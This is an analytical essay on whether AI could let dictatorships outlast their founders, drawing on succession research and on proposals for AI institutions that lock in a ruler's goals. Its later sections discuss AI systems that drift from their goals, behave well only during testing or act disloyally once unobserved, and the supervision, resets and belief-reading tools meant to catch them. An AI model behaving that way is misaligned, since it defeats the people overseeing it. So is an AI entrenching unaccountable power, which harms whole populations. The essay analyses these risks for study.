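# Whether AI could let dictatorships outlast their founders

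## The succession problem and the claim that AI could solve it

Whether advanced AI could let a dictatorship outlast its founder indefinitely depends largely on the succession problem, an old weakness of dictatorships. When a ruler dies or leaves office, his lieutenants may fight over who comes next, the regime may collapse, or the new ruler may have different goals from his predecessor. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare argued that AI could remove this weakness.

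Clare writes about totalitarian regimes, a narrower class than dictatorships. A totalitarian regime makes the whole population completely subservient to the state, usually through mass violence, surveillance and an official ideology. Most have lasted a few decades at best. The Nazis ruled Germany for twelve years, and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four. Clare uses "stable totalitarianism" to mean such a regime that lasts for centuries, millennia or longer.

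### Ruler, regime and goals

Political scientists distinguish a regime from its ruler. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, catalogued the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders can come from and who has a say over the choice of leader and over policy. A regime in this sense can easily survive its ruler. When Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt, hoping to bring down the secular regime he led, Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, succeeded him, and the same group went on governing under the same rules. A regime can also end while the country stays autocratic, as happened in Iran when the revolution of 1979 replaced a monarchy with rule by clerics. By 2014 the clerical regime had itself passed from one Supreme Leader to a second.

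By Geddes and colleagues' figures, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime, and more than half of those regime changes produced another autocracy. The figures cover every kind of leadership change, including coups and uprisings, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a ruler dies of natural causes.

Their scheme tracks leaders, regimes and unbroken spells of autocracy. It does not separately measure whether a dead ruler's goals survive, and those goals can be abandoned even when the regime continues. *A Hard Act to Follow* (Torigian 2023) discusses the successions to Stalin and Mao, which brought the more reform-minded Nikita Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping to power. The Communist Party kept its monopoly on power in both countries, so anyone counting regimes would score both handovers as successes, although Stalin and Mao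 might not have seen them that way.

### Three troubles in one

The succession problem bundles together difficulties that have different causes, and a remedy for one need not touch the others.

The most familiar part of the succession problem is the struggle over who rules next. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, explain it as a failure of coordination. A ruler keeps his supporters loyal by sharing the proceeds of power with them, and while he does, most of them prefer a safe position to risking a coup. But he cannot reward them after his death, and if there is no heir, nobody else can credibly promise to. So as he ages, they begin preparing for the fight. Some may attempt a coup early, because the rest will rally to whoever carries one off. The struggle therefore starts well before the ruler dies. Rush makes this point about personal dictatorships in general in *The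 Khrushchev Succession Problem*, where he argues that everyone knows a crisis will come some day and that this expectation shapes the years of stable rule.

Having an heir does not always help, either. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes how, after Henry III inherited the English throne as a boy, his regent William Marshal had to fight a civil war on his behalf while a French prince tried to take the crown, and how the regency had to reconfirm Magna Carta repeatedly.

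Even without a power struggle, a successor may have different aims from the dictator's, and this is mostly the problem Clare has in mind. In *Why Orwell would hate AI*, a newsletter for 80,000 Hours, he defines the succession problem as "the possibility for sociopolitical change, including liberalisation, after a dictator's death". His example in the profile for the same organisation is Mikhail Gorbachev, who took office a few years before the Soviet Union collapsed. The example is slightly awkward because the Soviet regime had already survived the deaths of Lenin, Stalin, Brezhnev and two more leaders. If succession brought it down, the cause was what one successor wanted rather than a fight over the office.

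The remaining problem arises while the ruler is still alive. Naming an heir reassures his supporters, but it also creates someone who gains from the ruler's early death and whose position lets him gather the means to arrange it. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. Rulers have good reason to worry about people close to them. According to figures by Milan Svolik, cited by Kokkonen and Sundell, most exits from office in authoritarian regimes between 1946 and 2008 broke the constitutional rules, and insiders organised more than two-thirds of those. A ruler who names no heir avoids creating this rival but leaves a struggle over the succession.

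The economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1987 that inheritance by the eldest son eases the dilemma, because a son is young enough to wait for power, unlike a brother or a general of the ruler's own age. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found a substantially lower risk of deposition where the eldest son inherited. For modern dictators who are not kings, Meng (2021) argues in *Winning the Game of Thrones* that constitutional succession rules can both reduce the threat of a coup against the incumbent and give the designated successor enough power to take over peacefully.

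Dictatorships already have partial solutions to the succession struggle and the crown-prince problem, one of which is centuries old. But neither a birth order nor a constitution can make the heir want what his predecessor wanted. If AI offers a dictator something new, it is most likely a way to do this.

### Clare's argument

The idea that technology might solve the succession problem predates the present interest in AI. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on the economics site Econlib (2005) that, as far as technology goes, "the great danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession". Caplan's essay on the subject was the main basis for 80,000 Hours' earlier profile, which Benjamin Hilton (2022) wrote under the same title. Hilton mentions longer-lived rulers as one way to reduce the chance of a troubled succession, and AI chiefly as a tool of surveillance and control. Clare's version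 gives AI a much larger role. Its premises are roughly as follows.

1. Totalitarian regimes will probably continue to exist. V-Dem, a research institute that studies democracy, classes about half of the world's countries as autocracies.
2. One of them could come to dominate a large part of the world, by force or by taking over a great power or a future world government.
3. Some combination of three forces has ended such regimes in the past: enemies abroad, resistance at home and the succession problem.
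4. AI could deal with enemies abroad. A state with far better AI than its rivals might conquer them, or threaten them into submission, and then watch for anyone catching up.
5. AI could deal with resistance at home, through surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons. Human soldiers have sometimes refused a dictator's orders.
6. AI could deal with succession, either by helping the ruler to live much longer or by continuing to pursue his goals after he is dead.
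7. A totalitarian regime could therefore last for millennia.

The argument depends on its third premise more than it appears to. The conclusion follows only if the list of forces is complete, or if the remedies for these three also work against anything else that might bring a regime down. Clare partly concedes this, writing that any change in institutions or values over time would leave a way out of totalitarian control, and that a would-be eternal dictator must prevent a great many social and technical changes that nobody can now foresee.

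The sixth premise is the one that matters here, and it gets remarkably little support: seven sentences, about 110 words, in a profile several thousand words long. Life extension has one of the seven, and that one is mostly a joke about an earlier ruler's failed attempt. The rest describe a regime that gives an AI system full control of the state's military, surveillance and cybersecurity resources and directs it to keep pursuing certain goals. Digital error correction would keep those goals constant, and a note adds that the system could exist in many copies and move to new hardware as the old wore out. On whether any of this is feasible, Clare sends the reader to a longer report by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.)

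Life extension would preserve the ruler, and his goals for as long as he does not change his mind, while the AI route would preserve his goals after he dies. It is unclear what would then happen to the regime. As Geddes and colleagues use the term, a regime depends on a group of people from whom leaders come. A state whose army and police answer to an AI system may no longer need such a group, and party bosses and generals would presumably foresee this.

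The crown-prince problem bears directly on Clare's proposal, but he does not discuss it. If a ruler puts an AI system in charge of the army during his lifetime, he has to be confident that it will not act against him and that nobody else can secretly redirect it. If he instead keeps the army in human hands until his death, he has to trust the people around him to complete the handover to the AI once he can no longer punish them, as in an ordinary succession.

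### How likely is it?

Clare published two estimates, and they differ by a factor of about a hundred. The first version of the profile gave a 10% chance that someone eventually invents an AI system that confers a decisive edge over rivals, a 3% chance that a totalitarian state gets it first (or that the first state to get it turns totalitarian), and a 1% chance that this state then manages to entrench its rule for ever:

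10% × 3% × 1% = 0.003%, or about 1 in 30,000.

By October 2024 80,000 Hours had updated the article in response to feedback. The revised calculation covers roughly the next century. It gives a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group tries it, and a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed:

25% × 25% × 5% ≈ 0.3%, or about 1 in 330.

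(Without rounding, the product is 0.3125%, or 1 in 320.) The steps also changed, because the first version required a totalitarian state to win a race or the winner to become totalitarian, while the second considers attempts by anyone with access to the technology. Even so, a hundredfold revision shows how little evidence supports these figures, and Clare says he is very uncertain about all of them.

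Neither calculation has a term for succession. In the revised one, it could belong in the first factor, as part of what is technically possible, or in the last, as part of what success requires. If it belongs wholly in the last, that factor's 5% is the chance of defeating rivals and resistance multiplied by the chance of solving succession once they are defeated. Those chances might be 50% and 10%, which would make succession the main obstacle, and certainty that AI solves it would raise the overall estimate tenfold, from 0.31% to about 3%. If they are instead 5.6% and 90%, the same certainty would raise the estimate only to 0.35%. Clare says that the figure is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist, which is some evidence for the second split but not conclusive.

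On Econlib in 2008, Caplan called a world totalitarian order "probably more likely than most people think". He gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. Spread evenly over ten centuries, that is about 0.5% per century, close to Clare's revised figure, although the two men are not estimating quite the same event.

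Caplan also gave conditional estimates, which Clare's profile reproduces. His 5% falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. Some of that gap follows from the definition, since a world government can hardly coexist with two hundred sovereign states. The rest reflects his theory of succession. He argues that a totalitarian state with freer and richer neighbours has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and that what they learn weakens their commitment. If he is right, a regime that removed its foreign rivals would also have partly solved its succession problem, with or without an AI system to inherit the state.

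David Althaus, who has written with Tobias Baumann on long-term risks from malevolent actors, objected to the first estimate for a different reason. He argued that a regime could do lasting damage without ruling the world, and thought it considerably more likely, perhaps above 1%, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control some non-trivial share of humanity's future, though he said he had not thought much about the number. He also questioned Clare's assumption that other countries would unite against a totalitarian superpower, pointing out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea to some extent do now. Autocracies produce perhaps 20–25% of world output, and a naive extrapolation would give them a similar share of the future. Another reader replied that today's grouping has no common ideology and would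 probably dissolve once it stopped being useful.

The objection counts against even the revised calculation. Clare himself suggests that totalitarianism may be most likely to shape the long-term future by taking over one powerful country, and he notes that such a country could copy or steal the technology it needed. Yet the last factor in his calculation still requires a decisive advantage over rivals. Althaus's extrapolation also has a gap, since it assumes that today's autocracies will not reform themselves. Whether they do depends largely on the succession problem.

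80,000 Hours no longer lists stable totalitarianism among its main priorities. In June 2025, *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) described it as a challenge the organisation had "previously listed". 80,000 Hours explained that it wanted an article framed instead around the use of AI to concentrate power, including cases where a small group takes control without totalitarian rule. That article, Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), has the organisation's highest priority rating, and in July 2026 the topic was second among the core problems in the site menu. Most of the article concerns how a few people might seize power. Hadshar mentions succession in only one line, saying that human dictators die but a government run by AI systems could preserve a leader's values permanently.

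## What happened to regimes when their rulers died

A dictator's death has usually been less dangerous to his regime than Clare's argument suggests. Most regimes have survived it, and few have suffered a coup. The dead ruler's goals have survived less well, and sometimes his own chosen successor has undone them.

### Seventy-nine deaths in office

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 autocratic rulers who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They use "regime" in much the same sense as Geddes and colleagues. They summarized their results in *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (Good Authority, 2016), which compares these deaths with the other ways dictators leave office, such as coups, revolts and term limits.

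| | Ruler died of natural causes | Ruler left in another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the ruler's exit | 6% | 32% |
| Where the regime fell, another autocracy followed | 70% | 54% |

Mass protests were also much rarer after a natural death. About ten of the 79 regimes had fallen by the following year, and only about three of those gave way to democracy.

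Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the calm to the people the ruler leaves behind. Coups and uprisings happen because powerful people, or many ordinary ones, want the ruler gone. When a ruler dies of natural causes, the people around him are those who had chosen to support him, and they owe their privileges to the system. They could lose those privileges in a fight over the succession, so they benefit from uniting behind a successor quickly.

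This seems to contradict Kokkonen and Sundell's theory, in which an ageing ruler's supporters start preparing for the fight before he is dead. Both accounts can be right, because a ruler whose supporters turn on him early doesn't get to die in office. The 79 rulers who died in office had held power for 16 years on average, against seven for rulers who left in other ways, and had survived any attempts to remove them. In 2016 Kendall-Taylor and Frantz listed Zimbabwe among the countries at elevated risk of instability if their rulers died in office. Its ruler, Robert Mugabe, turned 92 that year. The army forced him out in November 2017, while his wife and his former vice-president were competing to succeed him. A case like his counts as a coup, although it happened because people expected the ruler to die.

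The 43% in the table is also a low standard for comparison, because many of the other exits were coups and revolts, some of them meant to destroy the regime. A fairer comparison would be between the year of a ruler's death and ordinary years in the same regimes, and the published percentages allow a rough estimate. About 13% of the regimes had fallen by the year after the death. About 13% of the rest fell over the next four years, or about 3% a year. By this estimate, a death raises a regime's risk of falling roughly fourfold for a short time, though some of the difference arises because the weakest regimes fall first.

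About 22% of highly personalist dictatorships, in which power rests with one person rather than a strong party, army or royal family, collapsed when the ruler died, compared with 6% of institutionalised dictatorships. Recent coups or protests also raised the risk of collapse.

Few of the 79 rulers ran regimes as extreme as the totalitarian states Clare has in mind, so the average may be a poor guide to those states. A regime that survives can also change direction. Good Authority's own example is Uzbekistan, where Islam Karimov died in September 2016 and his prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, took over without trouble, although the constitution gave the post to the chairman of the Senate. Mirziyoyev then reversed some of Karimov's policies, freeing political prisoners and making the currency convertible.

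### Policy after the ruler has gone

If a dictatorship's policies come from its institutions, they should not change much when its ruler dies. Jones and Olken (2004) tested a version of this in *Do Leaders Matter?*, using economic growth. Leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth may be the cause of their departure rather than its result. Jones and Olken therefore looked only at leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found 57 usable cases between 1945 and 2000, including some in democracies.

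Economic growth changed after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders did. On average it improved, by as much as three percentage points a year where the leader had been highly autocratic. Mozambique is a dramatic example. Its economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986. His foreign minister, Joaquim Chissano, succeeded him, turned towards free markets, sought peace with the rebels and introduced multi-party politics. Growth after Machel's death averaged 2.4% a year. Their party, Frelimo, stayed in power throughout.

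Growth is an imperfect measure of a ruler's goals, since a more competent successor might get better results while pursuing the same goals. But Jones and Olken trace much of the effect to fiscal and monetary policy, which a ruler controls, and they find that small moves towards democracy tend to follow autocrats' deaths.

That last finding seems to conflict with Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, who see little sign of liberalisation after a death. Much of the difference probably comes from the length of time each study covers. Treisman (2014), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, finds that rising income makes dictatorships more democratic, but over 10 to 20 years and mainly after the ruler leaves. He lists 21 dictators under whom income per head passed $6,000 (in 1990 prices). While they ruled, their countries' democracy scores fell slightly on average. In the decade after they left, 16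 of the 21 countries liberalised, and the average rise was 8.1 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.1 for non-democracies in general.

Treisman counts every kind of exit, and only four of the 21 rulers died of natural causes in office: Francisco Franco in Spain, Leonid Brezhnev in the Soviet Union, Chiang Ching-kuo in Taiwan and Hafez al-Assad in Syria. Their countries' scores rose by 17, 7, 10 and 2 points respectively. Counting Syria's rise among the 16 liberalisations is generous, because Assad's son inherited the presidency and ruled as a dictator until rebels overthrew him in 2024.

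Treisman attributes the effect of a ruler's departure mainly to selection. Rulers inclined to reform either democratise their countries or lose power fairly soon, so those who last are seldom reformers. A successor comes from a wider group of potential rulers, and in a richer, better-educated country more of that group are willing to permit change. Dictators also make fewer changes of any kind after their first year, including increases in repression and new wars. Economic growth therefore creates a dilemma for a dictator, because it helps him keep power but makes the country harder to hand on intact to a son or a trusted aide.

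### The Soviet Union and China

Caplan regards succession as the main source of ideological change in the two largest totalitarian states. In extracts on Econlib, he points to the steep fall in killing inside the Soviet Union after Stalin's death, and to Deng Xiaoping's decision to let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives after Mao's. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan gives a rival explanation, that totalitarian leaderships gradually lose interest in remaking human nature and concentrate on keeping control. A regime could mellow in that way without anybody dying. But Stalin and Mao did not mellow much. Mao was 72 when he launched the Cultural Revolution, and Stalin's secret police were arresting doctors for an imaginary plot in the last months of his life.

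Stalin died in March 1953. Within weeks his successors had amnestied about a million prisoners, and in 1956 Khrushchev denounced him before a party congress. In CCP Watch's *Joseph Torigian on Elite Transitions in the USSR and the PRC*, Torigian disputes historians' older view that the struggles after Stalin and Mao were contests between rival programmes. He argues in The Diplomat's *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao* (2022) that Khrushchev won by obtaining compromising material about his rivals' part in Stalin's crimes and giving it to Marshal Zhukov, who controlled the armed forces and used it against them in the showdown of 1957. If Torigian is right, policy did not decide who won, and a dictator would have had little basis for predicting what would happen to his programme after his death.

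Clare's own example, Gorbachev, does not fit very well with the description of regimes that liberalise or collapse after "particularly oppressive leaders" go. Konstantin Chernenko, who was hardly such a leader, died in March 1985 after 13 months in office, and Gorbachev replaced him the next day. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, nearly seven years after that succession and 38 years after Stalin's death. (The regime lasted 74 years from the revolution of 1917, not the 79 given in the 80,000 Hours profile.) By the five-year test, Chernenko's death even counts as a successful handover.

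In China, Mao's chosen successor, Hua Guofeng, arrested Mao's widow and her allies within a month of his death in September 1976, but lost out to Deng within a few years. ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse* describes how Deng freed the peasants from Soviet-style collective farming but would not give up political power. Jones and Olken put average growth at 1.7% a year from 1952 to 1978 and 6.4% afterwards. *Sociopolitical factors shaping De-Stalinization and De-Maoization*, by Long, finds that Stalin and Mao left very similar legacies, which their successors treated very differently. The Chinese party never repudiated Mao as Khrushchev had repudiated Stalin, and it kept his portrait over Tiananmen Square while dismantling his economic programme. The Communist Party still rules, as Mao wanted, but the goals whose pursuit killed tens of millions of people did not survive him.

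### Spain and North Korea

Franco's succession was orderly, but his regime still ended soon after his death, and nearly everything he wanted it to do was abandoned. He named Prince Juan Carlos as his heir in 1969, and when he died in November 1975 the prince became king without a struggle. A year later Franco's own parliament voted to abolish itself under a reform law, and Spain held free elections in June 1977. Income per head had quadrupled under Franco, and historians cited by Treisman generally see this economic transformation as the underlying reason for the move to democracy.

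The family of North Korea's founder, Kim Il Sung, still rules the country, though he died in 1994 and his son and successor, Kim Jong Il, died in 2011. Kim Jong Il had been in public view for 14 years before he took over, and his own son, Kim Jong Un, for little more than one, so long preparation does not seem to have been essential. Kim Jong Un had his uncle, a powerful figure in the leadership, executed in 2013.

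In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, a discussion on Caplan's newsletter Bet On It, one contributor suggests that a dynasty might preserve a regime's character because a family can choose an heir as brutal as the founder. Other successors tend to be milder, in this view, because a founding dictator gets rid of everyone nearly as ruthless as himself. Another participant doubts that choosing among relatives selects for effective brutality. Taiwan's history supports that doubt, since Chiang Kai-shek's son inherited power and lifted martial law in 1987.

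Even the Kims have not kept every family goal. In January 2024 Kim Jong Un abandoned peaceful reunification with South Korea, which his father and grandfather had both professed, and had the monument to it in Pyongyang pulled down. He may have thought this would help the dynasty survive, and his grandfather, who founded it, might have agreed, but the decision was Kim's because his grandfather was no longer alive to object.

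### Iran in 1989 and 2026

Iran's clerical regime has now lost two Supreme Leaders. Ruhollah Khomeini, its founder, died of natural causes in June 1989, a few months after dismissing his designated heir for criticising the execution of prisoners. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the leader, appointed Ali Khamenei the next day. Jones and Olken note that politics then became relatively more moderate and that economic growth turned strongly positive. The ceasefire Iran had accepted in its war with Iraq the year before also contributed to these changes.

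On 28 February 2026, at the start of a war, US and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei and several senior commanders. The Assembly chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him about a week later, and the regime was still in power in early December. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the Doha Forum on 5 December that Iran was ready for more fighting but open to talks (Euronews, *Iran says US failed to achieve its war aims at Doha Forum*, 2026). He also admitted that he had never met the new leader (Israel National News, *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei*, 2026). He said this did not matter, because the system had survived by relying on "institutions and not individuals".

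An official in his position would say that, but the regime's survival for nine months under such conditions lends the claim some support. The case still falls outside Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's 79 cases because Khamenei did not die of natural causes, and a foreign attack may give a regime's elite a reason to unite that an ordinary death would not. Nine months is also short of their first checkpoint.

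Whether Khamenei's goals have survived is harder to judge. By June the son had issued a dozen written messages that repeated his father's confrontational ideology, according to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*. But nobody has seen him in public since his appointment, though the president and the head of the judiciary have reportedly met him. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that he missed his father's main funeral ceremonies without sending even a written message. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reports that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures makes the decisions and that the son's own power is unclear. If so, the messages are weak evidence about policy, because the group could repeat the father's language while pursuing different aims.

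### What existing remedies leave undone

A strong party gives the elite a place to agree on a successor, which probably explains much of the gap between the 22% and 6% collapse rates. Kokkonen and Sundell found that inheritance by the eldest son made European kings safer. Fixed rules can help too, but only while the ruler respects them. Torigian told The Diplomat that many in the Soviet and Chinese parties, having lived under Stalin and Mao, wanted rules that would bind their leaders, but that both parties failed to establish them. China adopted a two-term limit for its president in 1982, but Xi Jinping had it removed in 2018.

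*Institutions as Insurance*, an unpublished working paper by Shah, looks at 59 leaders who died in office. Where succession was "institutionalised", 2 of 30 successors later lost power irregularly, for instance in a coup, against 13 of 29 elsewhere. Half of Shah's score for institutionalisation reflects the strength of political parties and the other half how democratic the country is, so the figures do not show how much succession rules themselves matter. The 59 deaths also do not seem to be limited to dictatorships, so much of the gap may be the familiar difference between democracies and dictatorships. Shah does find that a higher score goes with longer survival among autocracies alone, where the democracy half of the score can vary only a little. That is best read as more evidence for the value of a strong party.

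A 6% risk is small for a regime that has to survive one death, but stable totalitarianism would have to survive many. Suppose that a new ruler takes over every 16 years, the average tenure of the 79, and that each handover carries the same independent risk of collapse. A century then contains about six successions and a millennium about 62:

0.94^6 ≈ 69% chance of surviving a century

0.94^62 ≈ 2% chance of surviving a millennium

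At the 13% risk for all 79 regimes, the chances of survival fall to about 43% and 1 in 5,600. The risk might decrease as a regime gets better at succession with practice, and the calculation leaves out every other danger. Still, over Clare's timescale even a well-run party would probably fail at some point, and an AI system that reduced the number of successions, or the risk in each, would make its survival significantly more likely.

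Over the next few decades, though, a ruler has more reason to fear for his aims than for his regime. The elite rallies round a successor to keep its own position, which gives it no particular reason to keep the dead ruler's programme. It may even do better by dropping that programme, as Deng's colleagues did. Franco settled who would succeed him as firmly as anyone, but he could not control what Juan Carlos would do in office.

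## An AI system that carries on a ruler's goals

An AI system could in principle serve as an heir whose aims the ruler had chosen, which Franco lacked. Clare only sketches the argument for this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) gives it in full. It argues that once AGI exists, a group with enough resources could build an institution that competently pursues almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. AI systems would do the institution's essential work, including the use of force. If such an institution held all the power in the world, the result would be value lock-in, meaning that the values of the powerful would be very unlikely to change for a very long time.

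The three authors claim that this would be feasible but say little about whether anyone would do it. They assume AI of roughly human ability because they think the argument needs nothing more capable. The institution has to preserve the goal, keep acting on it and defeat anyone who tries to stop it.

### Preserving the goal

Written instructions have not bound successors very well. After Mao's death, Hua Guofeng promised to uphold all of Mao's policy decisions and follow all his instructions. Deng undermined him with a slogan Mao had used, "seek truth from facts". Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point about the Bible, noting that nobody can ask its authors about dilemmas that new technology has created.

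They propose to store the goals in a mind instead. This could be a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain detailed enough to think as that person would. They expect AGI to arrive before emulation, so they focus on newly designed AI systems. Such a system would talk at length with the people whose goals it is meant to preserve, learn how they would settle a wide range of awkward cases, and store a great deal of data about them. Kim Jong Un could have asked such a system what his grandfather would have thought about giving up reunification.

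Protecting a digital mind from accidental damage is comparatively easy. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of corruption, independently of the others, and that the institution goes by the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two are corrupt:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

With five copies, the chance of failure is about 0.001%. If each copy has a 1% risk of damage per year and someone replaces the damaged copies every year, the chance of failure at some point in a thousand years is about 26% with three copies, 1% with five, and 0.03% with seven. Modern error-correcting codes are far more efficient than keeping whole spare copies. An earthquake can destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also spread its copies around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

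All this protects mistakes too. If the system learned the ruler's goals incorrectly, every copy will preserve the error. A dictator's goals can be especially hard to learn, since he may have spent decades hiding them from everyone around him. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the match need not be exact, because a group might prefer one imperfect transfer to an endless series of them between human generations. That should appeal to a ruler whose alternative is a son or a general. How much error he can tolerate depends on the goal. A ban on some weapon would survive a few odd rulings in borderline cases, but an instruction to "do what I would have wanted" might not.

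An emulation of the ruler's mind would not misunderstand the ruler's goals, but it might bring back rivalry within the regime. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy would pursue its own happiness and could come into conflict with the others.

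### Acting on the goal

The stored mind also has to run the country, or control the systems that do, and nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues concede that people know less about controlling such systems than about controlling other people, but they think a regime of this kind faces an easier alignment problem than usual. It would need only human-level systems, it could tolerate small errors, and it could use very slow and expensive methods because it could forbid anyone else to run a faster system. If alignment fails anyway, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge instead of the dictator.

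Even if an AI system is aligned with the ruler's goals when it takes over, its goals may change later. Error correction ensures that the computers hold the right data and run the program correctly, but it doesn't prevent value drift that comes from learning, and a system that governs a country has to keep learning. Learning would leave the goals unchanged if they were stored separately and it never modified them. But human goals seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and those of AI systems may be too. Goals also rely on concepts that can stop fitting the world. For example, an instruction to advance the working class would need interpretation once machines did all the work.

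The remedies that Finnveden and colleagues propose mostly rely on restoring software to an earlier state. For a new kind of case, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original system, explains the situation and asks for a ruling. Whoever writes the explanation could slant it, so the institution starts several copies, gives them the evidence in different orders and lets them argue. It resets systems that do routine work as often as it can. Where a job requires long experience, less experienced copies supervise and retest the system that does it, and majority votes remove random changes. If a particular argument keeps unsettling the systems, the institution can train weaker systems to recognise the argument and keep it from reaching the others. In the extreme, the institution could halt philosophy, or all technical progress.

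Voting works only if the errors are independent. If the earlier example also includes a 0.1% chance that something corrupts every copy at once, three copies fail about 0.13% of the time, and a million copies still fail 0.1% of the time. Copies of one AI system share their training and therefore their blind spots. Some of the proposed remedies also require copies to discuss a case, and they may influence one another when they do.

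The institution could collect the votes before any discussion, but supervisors have to look at the work they supervise, and whatever changed the supervised system's goals could change theirs too. Finnveden and colleagues anticipate this and suggest that a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm and have the whole group reset. This is much safer than a majority vote. If an argument had a 90% chance of corrupting each supervisor, independently of the others, the majority would nearly always be wrong, but the chance that none of fifty supervisors objected would be only about 0.5%. The drawback is that any faulty supervisor could stop the work.

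Direct measurements of goal drift cover very short periods. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, though every model drifted to some degree. Models have improved a great deal since then, but tests this short are still poor evidence about whether an AI system would keep a ruler's goals for a thousand years.

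A system may behave well during retesting in order to pass. Finnveden and colleagues reply that testers at least as capable as the system could design tests that it cannot tell from real situations. But they concede that some situations would take too long to simulate or be too hard to fake, and that a disloyal system able to recognise them could behave badly only in those situations. They propose supervising the system whenever such a situation arises.

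It would be especially hard for a ruler to test how an AI system will behave after his death, because a system with other plans could wait until it was sure he was gone. Finnveden and colleagues suggest using tools that read and edit an AI system's beliefs, so that testers could see what it would do if it were certain that nobody was testing it. With good enough tools, a ruler could see how the system would act after he died. It is uncertain whether such tools will exist, but Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution willing to choose its systems for transparency, and to give up a lot for it, could more likely than not make them highly transparent.

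They say their arguments about storage and defence "seem solid", while those about alignment and drift are "somewhat less certain". They know of no credible objection to total stability but cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could accept complete stagnation. The millennia Clare discusses are well within that range, so their doubts about alien civilisations and the death of the sun hardly matter here. The need to accept stagnation matters more, because few regimes could do so.

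### Staying in power

The argument about defence assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. Such an institution could have AI systems do everything necessary for its survival, so strikes and mutinies would not hurt it, and it could watch everyone who might build a weapon or a rival institution. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning one human-level AI system to watch each person. They estimate that renting enough computing power for one such system cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and a similar fall over another decade would bring the annual cost per person to between about $300 and $15,000. They doubt that a dominant institution would need to assign a system to every person.

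A single country with rivals is in a much worse position. It cannot forbid foreigners to build faster AI systems, so the slow and careful approach to alignment may leave it behind. Constant resets, bans on unsettling ideas and a halt to research would all weaken it further. Its copies of the AI system are also easier to destroy. An enemy that can kill a country's leader and several of his commanders in one day, as happened in Iran, can presumably find most of that country's data centres. The regime could hide copies abroad, but they would not command an army.

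MacAskill's version relies on dominance somewhat less. He describes an AI-enforced constitution, which a leading power could set up in four steps:

1. It aligns an AGI so that the AGI understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police system to obey the constitution and to defer to the AGI in disputes.
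3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check whether the systems now in charge still follow the constitution.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. He first describes a global hegemon doing this, then adds that a single country could do the same at home. The country's arrangement would last indefinitely if the country later became dominant or could keep a stable share of world power, for instance because defence had become much easier than attack. Two rivals might even let AI systems enforce a permanent treaty, if each could verify what the other's systems would do.

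A reader of Forethought's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked whether several AI institutions with conflicting values would be subject to natural selection. One answer is that aligned AI systems might be equally competent whatever goals they served, so competition would not favour any particular values. But competition would still favour institutions that spent less on preventing their values from drifting, and an AI system carrying on a dictator's goals would spend a lot on this.

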